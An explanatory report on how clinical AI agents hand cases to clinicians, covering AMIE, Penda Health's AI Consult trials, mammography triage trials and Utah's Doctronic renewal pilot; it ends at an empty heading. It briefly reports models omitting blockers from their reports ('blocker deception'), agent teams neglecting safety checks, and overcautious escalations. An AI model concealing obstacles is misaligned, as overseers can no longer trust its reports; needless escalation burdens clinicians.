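An agent that defers every case does not have to judge its own reliability. Google tested this arrangement with AMIE, its conversational medical AI. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that interviews the patient but withholds any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A separate guardrail agent checks each reply before it is sent and rewrites it if it contains such advice.

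After the interview, the system writes a SOAP note, a standard record of the patient's account, measurements, assessment and plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A supervising doctor sees the note and message beside the full transcript, can edit both, and then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients by text in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario three times: with AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes. The supervising doctors didn't know who had done the interview. Software scored the diagnoses, and independent doctors rated the other results.

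| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Patient message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favorably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But this compares two separate studies, and the supervising doctors found the work demanding. AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review.

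The supervisors' edits did not improve AMIE's diagnoses in 93% of scenarios, and made them worse in 22%. However, the supervisors had no special training in the task, and they did correct invented details and add missing escalations.

The comparison between AMIE and the clinicians is also less fair than it looks in the table. Doctors are used to giving advice as they talk, and few work by typing. The patients were actors (AMIE has since been used with real patients), and all the researchers worked for Google or its parent company.

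The study tested the quality of AMIE's handoffs, not how well it would choose which cases to defer, because AMIE deferred every case. It found a weakness with urgent cases. Supervisors complained that they had too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly. In one published example, AMIE's note didn't mention that the patient might need to go to the hospital. A note like that could sit in a queue for hours while the patient waits at home.

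### Eighty tasks at once

All of these tests gave the model one case at a time. Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* describes a March 2026 study that simulated a busy hospital system, with up to 80 tasks arriving together. The tasks included finding patient information, extracting data and calculating drug doses. At 80 tasks, a single agent that handled everything was right 16% of the time. A system in which a coordinating agent passed each task to a specialized agent used as little as a 65th of the computing power and stayed accurate, though the announcement doesn't give its accuracy figure.

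If clinical agents behave this way, they will be least reliable when the clinic is busiest. They would also keep more cases at those times if the threshold for keeping a case falls as the backlog grows. Running a separate session for each patient might avoid the problem, but the clinic should test the agent at Monday-morning volume before relying on accuracy figures from single cases.

### Unreported obstacles and problems nobody owns

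A handoff can also fail because the agent leaves out what it couldn't do, or because no part of the system is responsible for the whole case. The evidence for these failures comes from two sets of tests outside medicine.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions.

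In a clinic, the missing file might be a kidney test that the agent couldn't open. If the agent writes only "renewal reviewed", the nurse has no reason to look for the result. Instructing the model to report such gaps may help, but it would be safer to have ordinary software record every failed lookup and unanswered call and print the list in the deferral message, whether or not the model mentions them.

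*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents built on the same model. In one task, the agents used 400 synthetic patient records to write software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No solution could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases in the test set would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even if the software treated no one unnecessarily.

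Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so using a more capable model doesn't reliably widen or narrow it.

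Agents in teams mostly stuck to their own part of the work. They were less likely to run the finished software on patient records or to fix a dangerous result when they saw one. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but they may not be the whole cause, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them.

Telling the programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap, and having agents review one another's work was unreliable. The best results came from giving one agent responsibility for the whole system's safety and the authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write a shared safety document.

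This seems to conflict with the Mount Sinai result, in which dividing the work helped, but each dose calculation has its own right answer, whereas the sepsis software was safe only if all its pieces worked together. A renewal is more like the sepsis software, because one component might interview the patient, another search the record and a third write the message. Each could do its part correctly without any of them connecting the new water tablet with the missing blood test. A clinic can still divide the work, but one component should review the whole case and decide whether to defer it.

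### What constructed cases leave out

Patients rarely describe their problems as fully as the test cases do. Half of the messages in the psychiatric test were longer than 564 words, and the researchers designed each one to contain every fact needed to judge its urgency. A caller who wants a refill may say a quarter as much and leave out one of those facts. These tests also scored only the model's first reply, so they don't show whether it would have asked the right question next.

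Tests of longer conversations often use another language model to play the patient, which can mislead. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated users, these did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted the human ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that models can ask questions and all get the same replies.

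The mix of cases is artificial too. The psychiatric test had equal numbers of cases at each urgency level, whereas only ten of the 200 daily requests in the example clinic need a clinician. The chatbots rated 53.8% of routine cases as more urgent than they were. If an agent overrated the other 190 requests at the same rate and deferred every overrated one to the nurse, the nurse would receive about 102 unneeded cases a day.

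Most of these tests also end once the model makes its recommendation. Only the AMIE study had doctors receive the cases, and they had agreed to review them. None of the tests measured whether a nurse with a full inbox would open the message in time.

A clinic can fill part of the gap by having volunteers phone the agent and describe prepared scenarios in their own words, though it would need a fair number of calls. If the agent escalated all 59 test emergencies, the clinic could be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 5% of calls like those. With one miss, that limit would rise to about 8%.

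## Randomized trials of AI alerts and AI sorting in live care

Test calls can show whether an agent escalates an emergency, but finding out whether patients do better once busy staff receive its messages takes a comparison in working clinics. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has hosted two such comparisons. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, then spend a year as interns, and often have no senior colleague to ask. In January 2025, Penda gave about half of these officers AI Consult, a tool that reads their notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes.

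AI Consult's alerts, like an agent's deferrals, depend on a hurried person acting on a message from software. AI Consult is not itself an agent, because it can't prescribe or close a case, and an officer sees every patient.

### How AI Consult interrupts

Penda's first version, in 2024, worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs in the background of every visit and returns one of three colors:

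- Green is a checkmark, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. They can still leave their decision unchanged.

Penda added the green checkmark because, without it, clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was still on its way.

Penda took several attempts to decide when to call the model. It first considered doing so when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda settled on calling the model whenever the clinician finished one of five fields in the record (main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis and medications) and moved on.

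That rule could set off repeated alerts. A red alert about an earlier step could appear while the clinician was still typing, and clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the current field. The click sent half-written notes to the model, which could return another red alert. Engineers found this loop in testing and stopped acknowledgments from triggering the model. A clinical agent could have the same fault if it reassesses a case every time a nurse clicks "accept".

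Penda defined each color with descriptions and examples, rather than numerical thresholds, in its instructions to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. Missing details of the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required officers to change how they recorded histories, so Penda relaxed the rule.

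More problems appeared once clinicians were using the tool, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). It flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, though Penda doesn't routinely take them. Penda staff who watched clinicians at work also found that responses arrived too late because the system was handling so many calls at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

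### The 2025 study

Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each of 15 clinics would get the tool. For the others, the model ran in "shadow mode", logging alerts but not displaying them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits between January 30 and April 18, 2025, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits.

A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

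The physicians judged the care from notes, though, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some care may have looked better because the clinician had described it more fully. When two physicians rated the same visit, they also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it.

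Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on at least one part of the visit was red. The share started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved barely more problems than those who couldn't. Penda then began what it called active deployment, in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and Penda showed each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed near 40% without it.

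In the first month, before the coaching, the tool's effect on treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Coaching is a plausible reason for the later improvement, but Penda was also fixing the tool's slow responses around that time, and no group had the repaired tool without the coaching. Clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates improved at first and then slipped back.

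In the group with the tool, the share of visits with a red response on the first pass also fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool may have been learning to practice better medicine, or learning what to write to avoid a red response. The physicians' ratings suggest that at least some of the drop came from better medicine.

Those ratings can also be used to check the colors. The table shows the share of visits in which physicians found an error, by the model's final color for that part of the visit.

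| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colors were informative about three of the four parts, but not about the choice of tests. About a third of the treatment plans that AI Consult marked green contained an error by the physicians' standard, and an agent that settled every green plan would have let those errors through. That standard is strict and the raters often disagreed, but the figure is a reason for caution about letting a tool that works as a safety net close cases.

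Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. For an officer who sees 20 patients a day, the difference would add up to more than an hour.

### Two deaths

Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. Two of the patients died. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

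One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The model had logged several red alerts to check the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician could not see them.

The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The visit was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgments.

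A clinic should therefore have acknowledgment working before an agent handles its first real case. The first death raises a harder problem for clinics that plan to run an agent silently before launch, as many sensibly will. Having someone watch the silent alerts and step in would be impractical, because about 40% of the visits in the silent group ended in red. It would be more practical to have a short list of red-flag symptoms that still alert staff during the silent run.

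### The randomized trial

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), began four days after the first ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases met this definition.

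| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favors the tool. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinics like the first also had more failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

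Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the adjusted estimate, and its confidence interval runs from a substantial benefit to a slight harm, so the trial doesn't show whether the tool helped patients.

The notes did improve. Among 2,000 visits that the physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the software made it easy to copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better note doesn't always mean the officer reasoned better. The researchers found no clear difference in specific decisions, such as correct antibiotic use in patients with fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure, though some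 of those patient groups were small.

### Good alerts, partly followed

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and clearly unsafe and inappropriate in 1.1%. Yet officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

The reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed some of it. A log that recorded only whether the officer clicked an acknowledgment button, or even whether the prescription changed, would have made most of these cases look like successes.

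Inaccurate alerts gave hospital staff good reason to ignore sepsis warnings, but inaccuracy can't be the main explanation here. One possible explanation is that advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being very useful. Advice to record a missing measurement, for example, is nearly always appropriate but may not matter much. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told Michigan Public that the recommendations are seldom wrong but that she finds them helpful about half the time. She also said her team may see five or six patients an hour.

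The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the earlier study Penda had coached its clinicians and ranked them. The left-in-red rate halved during that coaching and ranking, so a clinic that only installs an agent should probably expect results closer to the trial's. Ranking people by how often they obey software has obvious dangers, though, particularly for staff who already feel watched.

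### Why better decisions may not have shown up in outcomes

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but few changes to primary care have an effect that large. By a similar calculation, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take around 40,000 patients. Hospitalizations and deaths are rarer still. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

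Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that when illnesses get better by themselves, even a real improvement in reasoning changes few outcomes.

A two-week follow-up misses some of the benefits of alerts. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she was about to diagnose with a cold and send home. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate, so she listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Had she missed it, his cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and the visit would have counted as a success in a trial like this one.

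Outcomes that depend on what patients do can make better care look worse. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients presumably wanted the antibiotic, so if AI Consult persuades an officer to withhold one, that patient may be more likely to come back unhappy.

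The trial may have understated any benefit of AI Consult for two reasons. The alert review shows that officers acted on only some of the good advice. Because the trial came so soon after the earlier study, some officers in the comparison group had also probably used AI Consult already and kept the habits they learned from it.

Another possible explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The small number of treatment failures is enough to explain the inconclusive main result, but specific decisions also showed little change, so the explanation about notes can't be dismissed.

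### Sorting mammograms instead of interrupting

AI Consult interrupts people in the middle of a task. Software can also decide, before anyone opens a case, how much human attention it gets. The best evidence on this comes from breast screening. Many European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reports that this means hundreds of images a week for each radiologist, most with no sign of cancer, while radiologists are scarce.

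*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms expected at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10 or that the software failed to score. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the image before turning on the marks.

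*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a negative screening result and the next screening round, so they include cancers the radiologists missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
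| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers against 93, but the ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not establish a decrease. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

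The rise in sensitivity therefore comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, rather than from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early form, which is reassuring, and later screening rounds will provide more evidence.

MASAI also shows radiologists readily overruling software. The software labeled 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had recalled everyone with a score of 10, about 7% of women would have come back for more tests instead of 2%. Specialists who read thousands of mammograms a year and can see the image are better placed to overrule software than a nurse reading a summary of a phone call.

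The trials differ in too many other ways to show whether sorting works better than interrupting staff. Radiologists check a mammogram for one disease, and a biopsy eventually shows whether it is present. MASAI also combined sorting with scores and marks on the images. The sorting accounts for the saved work, and the scores and marks probably account for much of the extra detection, but the trial can't separate their effects.

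Almost all of the reduction in work came from dropping the second reader. A clinic where one nurse checks each refill request has no second reader to drop, so it can save a comparable amount of work only by letting some requests through with no human check.

### When no human reads the scan

In a Spanish trial called AITIC, no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI classified as low risk, according to cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* (2026). The trial was paired, meaning that it compared both strategies on the same women's scans. In ScreenTrustCAD, covered in the 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a UK study in which AI sent some mammograms to a panel of senior readers after human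 readers had cleared them.

| Study | What the AI decided | Random assignment | Human reads every scan | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One reader or two | Yes | Yes | 44% fewer readings, 29% more cancers found |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Served as one of two readers | No, paired | Yes | Detection about the same or slightly higher (ratio 1.04) |
| AITIC | Whether anyone reads the scan | No, paired | No | 64% less work, 15% more cancers found, 15% more recalls |
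| GEMINI | Which cleared scans to reopen | No | Yes | Designed to find more cancers, at the price of extra review |

AITIC is the closest of these to an agent that settles some cases itself. It left low-risk scans unread, which saved more work than MASAI's approach, and detection still rose. But the AI strategy also recalled more women for further tests, and the increase exceeded the trial's limit. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study but advises against using the average because the studies addressed different questions.

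AI can also choose who gets an extra examination. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which AI selected women for an additional MRI scan. Outside breast screening, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in colonoscopy, which researchers have also studied in randomized trials. Imaging has an advantage over phone calls in this work because an image doesn't depend on what a patient remembers to mention.

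### What this leaves open about agents

Random assignment avoids the confounding that weakened the evidence for sepsis alerts. MASAI and the second Penda study randomly assigned who got the AI, so their comparisons measure the effect of the whole arrangement, including the alerts that staff ignored. But they didn't randomize its parts separately. Officers chose which red alerts to follow, so comparing patients by whether their officer followed one would bring the confounding back.

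Both trials also kept a human on every case, so neither could produce a missed deferral, in which the AI fails to hand a case to a human when it should. They measured the effects of adding software to a clinician's judgment or using it to reduce the number of clinicians. The Penda trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or referral when they arrived, so it provides little evidence about escalation.

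To count missed deferrals, a trial of an agent would need outcome data that don't depend on the agent. MASAI had such data in the regional cancer registry, which recorded cancers whether or not anyone had recalled the woman. A clinic could use the weekly list of emergency visits and deaths suggested earlier, if the list covered every hospital in the area.

A trial would need many requests to detect a change in serious harm. Suppose an agent misses one case in every 200 requests, and one in 20 missed cases leads to serious harm, which works out to one seriously harmed patient per 4,000 requests. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 190,000 requests, or 95 days at ten clinics that each handle 200 requests a day. The trial would have to run longer to account for differences between clinics.

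Researchers would do better to randomize whole clinics, or to switch the agent on and off by week, than to randomize individual patients. The same nurses handle the agent's deferrals and everyone else's messages, so if the agent sends them too many deferrals, patients in the comparison group wait longer too. The trial would then show little difference between the groups, even though both were worse off.

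Trials are also slow. MASAI recruited its first women in 2021 and published its interval cancer results in 2026. The Penda trial tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and appeared more than a year later, when much stronger models were available. A clinic whose vendor updates the agent every few months will rarely have trial results for the version it is running. It could still run a quicker trial of its own, such as randomizing between two layouts of the deferral message and comparing how soon a qualified person acts on the patient's problem.

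## Records from AI agents now handing work to clinicians

Clinics that can't wait for a trial can look at agents already in use. The most detailed public record comes from Utah, where the company Doctronic began testing a prescription-renewal agent in January 2026. Duke Cancer Institute is extending a phone agent to all its sites, and a Boston clinic has tried AMIE, the Google system described earlier, with real patients. None of these records comes from a randomized comparison, so they are better evidence of how a handoff works than of whether it makes patients safer.

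### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The law doesn't normally let software renew prescriptions, but Utah can waive some state rules for companies that test AI under its supervision. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's agent renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The agent may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. About 190 drugs are eligible, including lisinopril, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners.

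A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records.
3. The agent asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
4. The agent either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

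The agent has to escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, if the case falls outside guidelines, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system.

The agreement promises "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases but sets no time limit and names no backup if the physician doesn't respond. If the agent can't identify the patient or read the prescription, it apologizes and gives them an email address for technical support instead of referring them to a clinician. Someone with three blood pressure tablets left and a smudged label would be sent to a help desk, and nobody would be responsible for the renewal.

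If the woman who grabbed the counter had asked this agent for her lisinopril, the pharmacy records would probably have shown her new water tablet, which was missing from her clinic's list. She might also have mentioned her stomach bug when asked about recent illness. But the agent might not have seen her last kidney test, because the pilot doesn't require access to a patient's health record.

### Three phases of physician review

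| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 differently, saying that the company samples only 10% of cases. If that is right, the plan has become looser since the parties signed it.

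The sample in phase 3 is the main check on renewals that no physician sees, and it would find few mistakes. Suppose the agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them should have gone to a physician. A 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10% sample about 41%. The reviewer must also notice the error. If reviewers caught a third of errors, as doctors did when checking AI-drafted messages to patients, the chance of finding even one would be between 8% and 16% a month.

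The agreement has two other safeguards. A language model reviews every conversation, and Doctronic must report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. But the doctor who treats a harmed patient may never tell the company.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results that the state released. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. They called the other 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

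| Agent's decision | Physician's judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Appropriate | 66 |
| Renew | More information needed | 6 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase 1 after about seven months, which suggests the number is in the low hundreds. It could be higher, because some patients made several requests and the state could have extended the phase beyond 250 patients. If there were 250 requests, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 86% to 94% for the 91% figure and about 57% to 78% for the 69% figure.

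When the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases that the agent wanted to renew. The second review could only raise the figure from 91% or leave it unchanged, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. In a fairer check, the second physician would also have reviewed some of the renewals that the first had approved.

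The agent's apparent sensitivity depends heavily on which cases count as missed deferrals. If every request for more information counts, the agent escalated 19 of the 26 cases that needed a human, or 75% before rounding. If only the 3% that neither physician approved count, its sensitivity was 90%.

### Why agreement doesn't measure missed deferrals

Even 75% could be too high, because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about dizziness, or left "had to grab the counter" out of its notes, the physician would see a routine request and approve it. This would be recorded as agreement, although both had missed the problem.

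The physicians also worked for the company whose product they were judging, and they reviewed a decision that the agent had already made, which can lead to automation bias. This doesn't show that they were careless, but their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent decision would be.

A better test would have physicians phone a random sample of patients, take the history again without seeing the agent's notes, and decide for themselves. This would estimate how often the agent failed to defer when it should have, which the published agreement rates do not. It would still miss anything the patient told neither the agent nor the physician.

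The pilot's safety record has similar limits. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its agent and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

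A physician approved every renewal, so this record can't show what the agent would do alone in phase 3. The sample is also small. Even if none of 180 renewals had caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 60.

The nine overly cautious escalations per 100 requests are less worrying. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would save physicians some work, but it could also let through some of the 19 requests the system was right to escalate. The company should test any change while physicians still review every case, since extra mistakes will be much harder to find after that review ends.

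### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the pilot started. Its members argued that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgment because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose if necessary and make sure the drug still works.

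The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the agent missed its safety benchmarks. It also invited the board, which has only an advisory role, to review the data. The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's broader objection, because the plan is to remove physician approval later.

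Critics also complained that the agent lacks access to full health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such records matter most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats. But it argues that ordinary renewals are often made with little more information than the agent has. Pharmacists can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each one.

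The memorandum also cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. If the agent could renew prescriptions only with a full record or after a video visit, some of these adults might go without their medicine. The state therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic asks patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and notes the reason if they decline both.

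Part of the argument for this compromise is hard to accept. The memorandum says full records would add only modest protection because the eligible list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the memorandum proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before the agent renews either drug.

Its proposals for riskier drugs are more useful, because they replace the vague idea of "clinical complexity" with rules that someone can check:

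- The agent would no longer renew flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.
- Before renewing a blood thinner or clopidogrel, it would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like emergency, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would go to a physician.
- Patients on these drugs would first get a 30-day supply, then see a physician at around 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year.
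- Patients on chlorthalidone, a water tablet, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

These rules would probably add to the 28% of cases that the agent escalates. They still rely on patients to answer the bleeding questions accurately, although the blood tests don't depend on those answers.

The state also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposes removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Without these changes, the agent could take over a clinical decision while the company avoided much of the responsibility for it.

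In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the agent is safe to use independently. The College wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the agent misses significant problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or treats some groups of patients worse. It urged the board to oppose any move to renewals without physician approval until that evidence exists. This is a reasonable standard for phase 3, and the figures published so far don't meet it.

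The dispute has not stopped the program. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in July that the US Food and Drug Administration had signaled it did not plan to intervene. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had set up a joint working group. By October, Utah's pilots also included Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

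Doctronic also hopes to add more drugs, including some injections. In a commentary that TechTarget summarizes, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company expands a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Agreement figures for 190 common drugs would be weak evidence of how well the agent handles a new class of drug.

### Duke's phone agent

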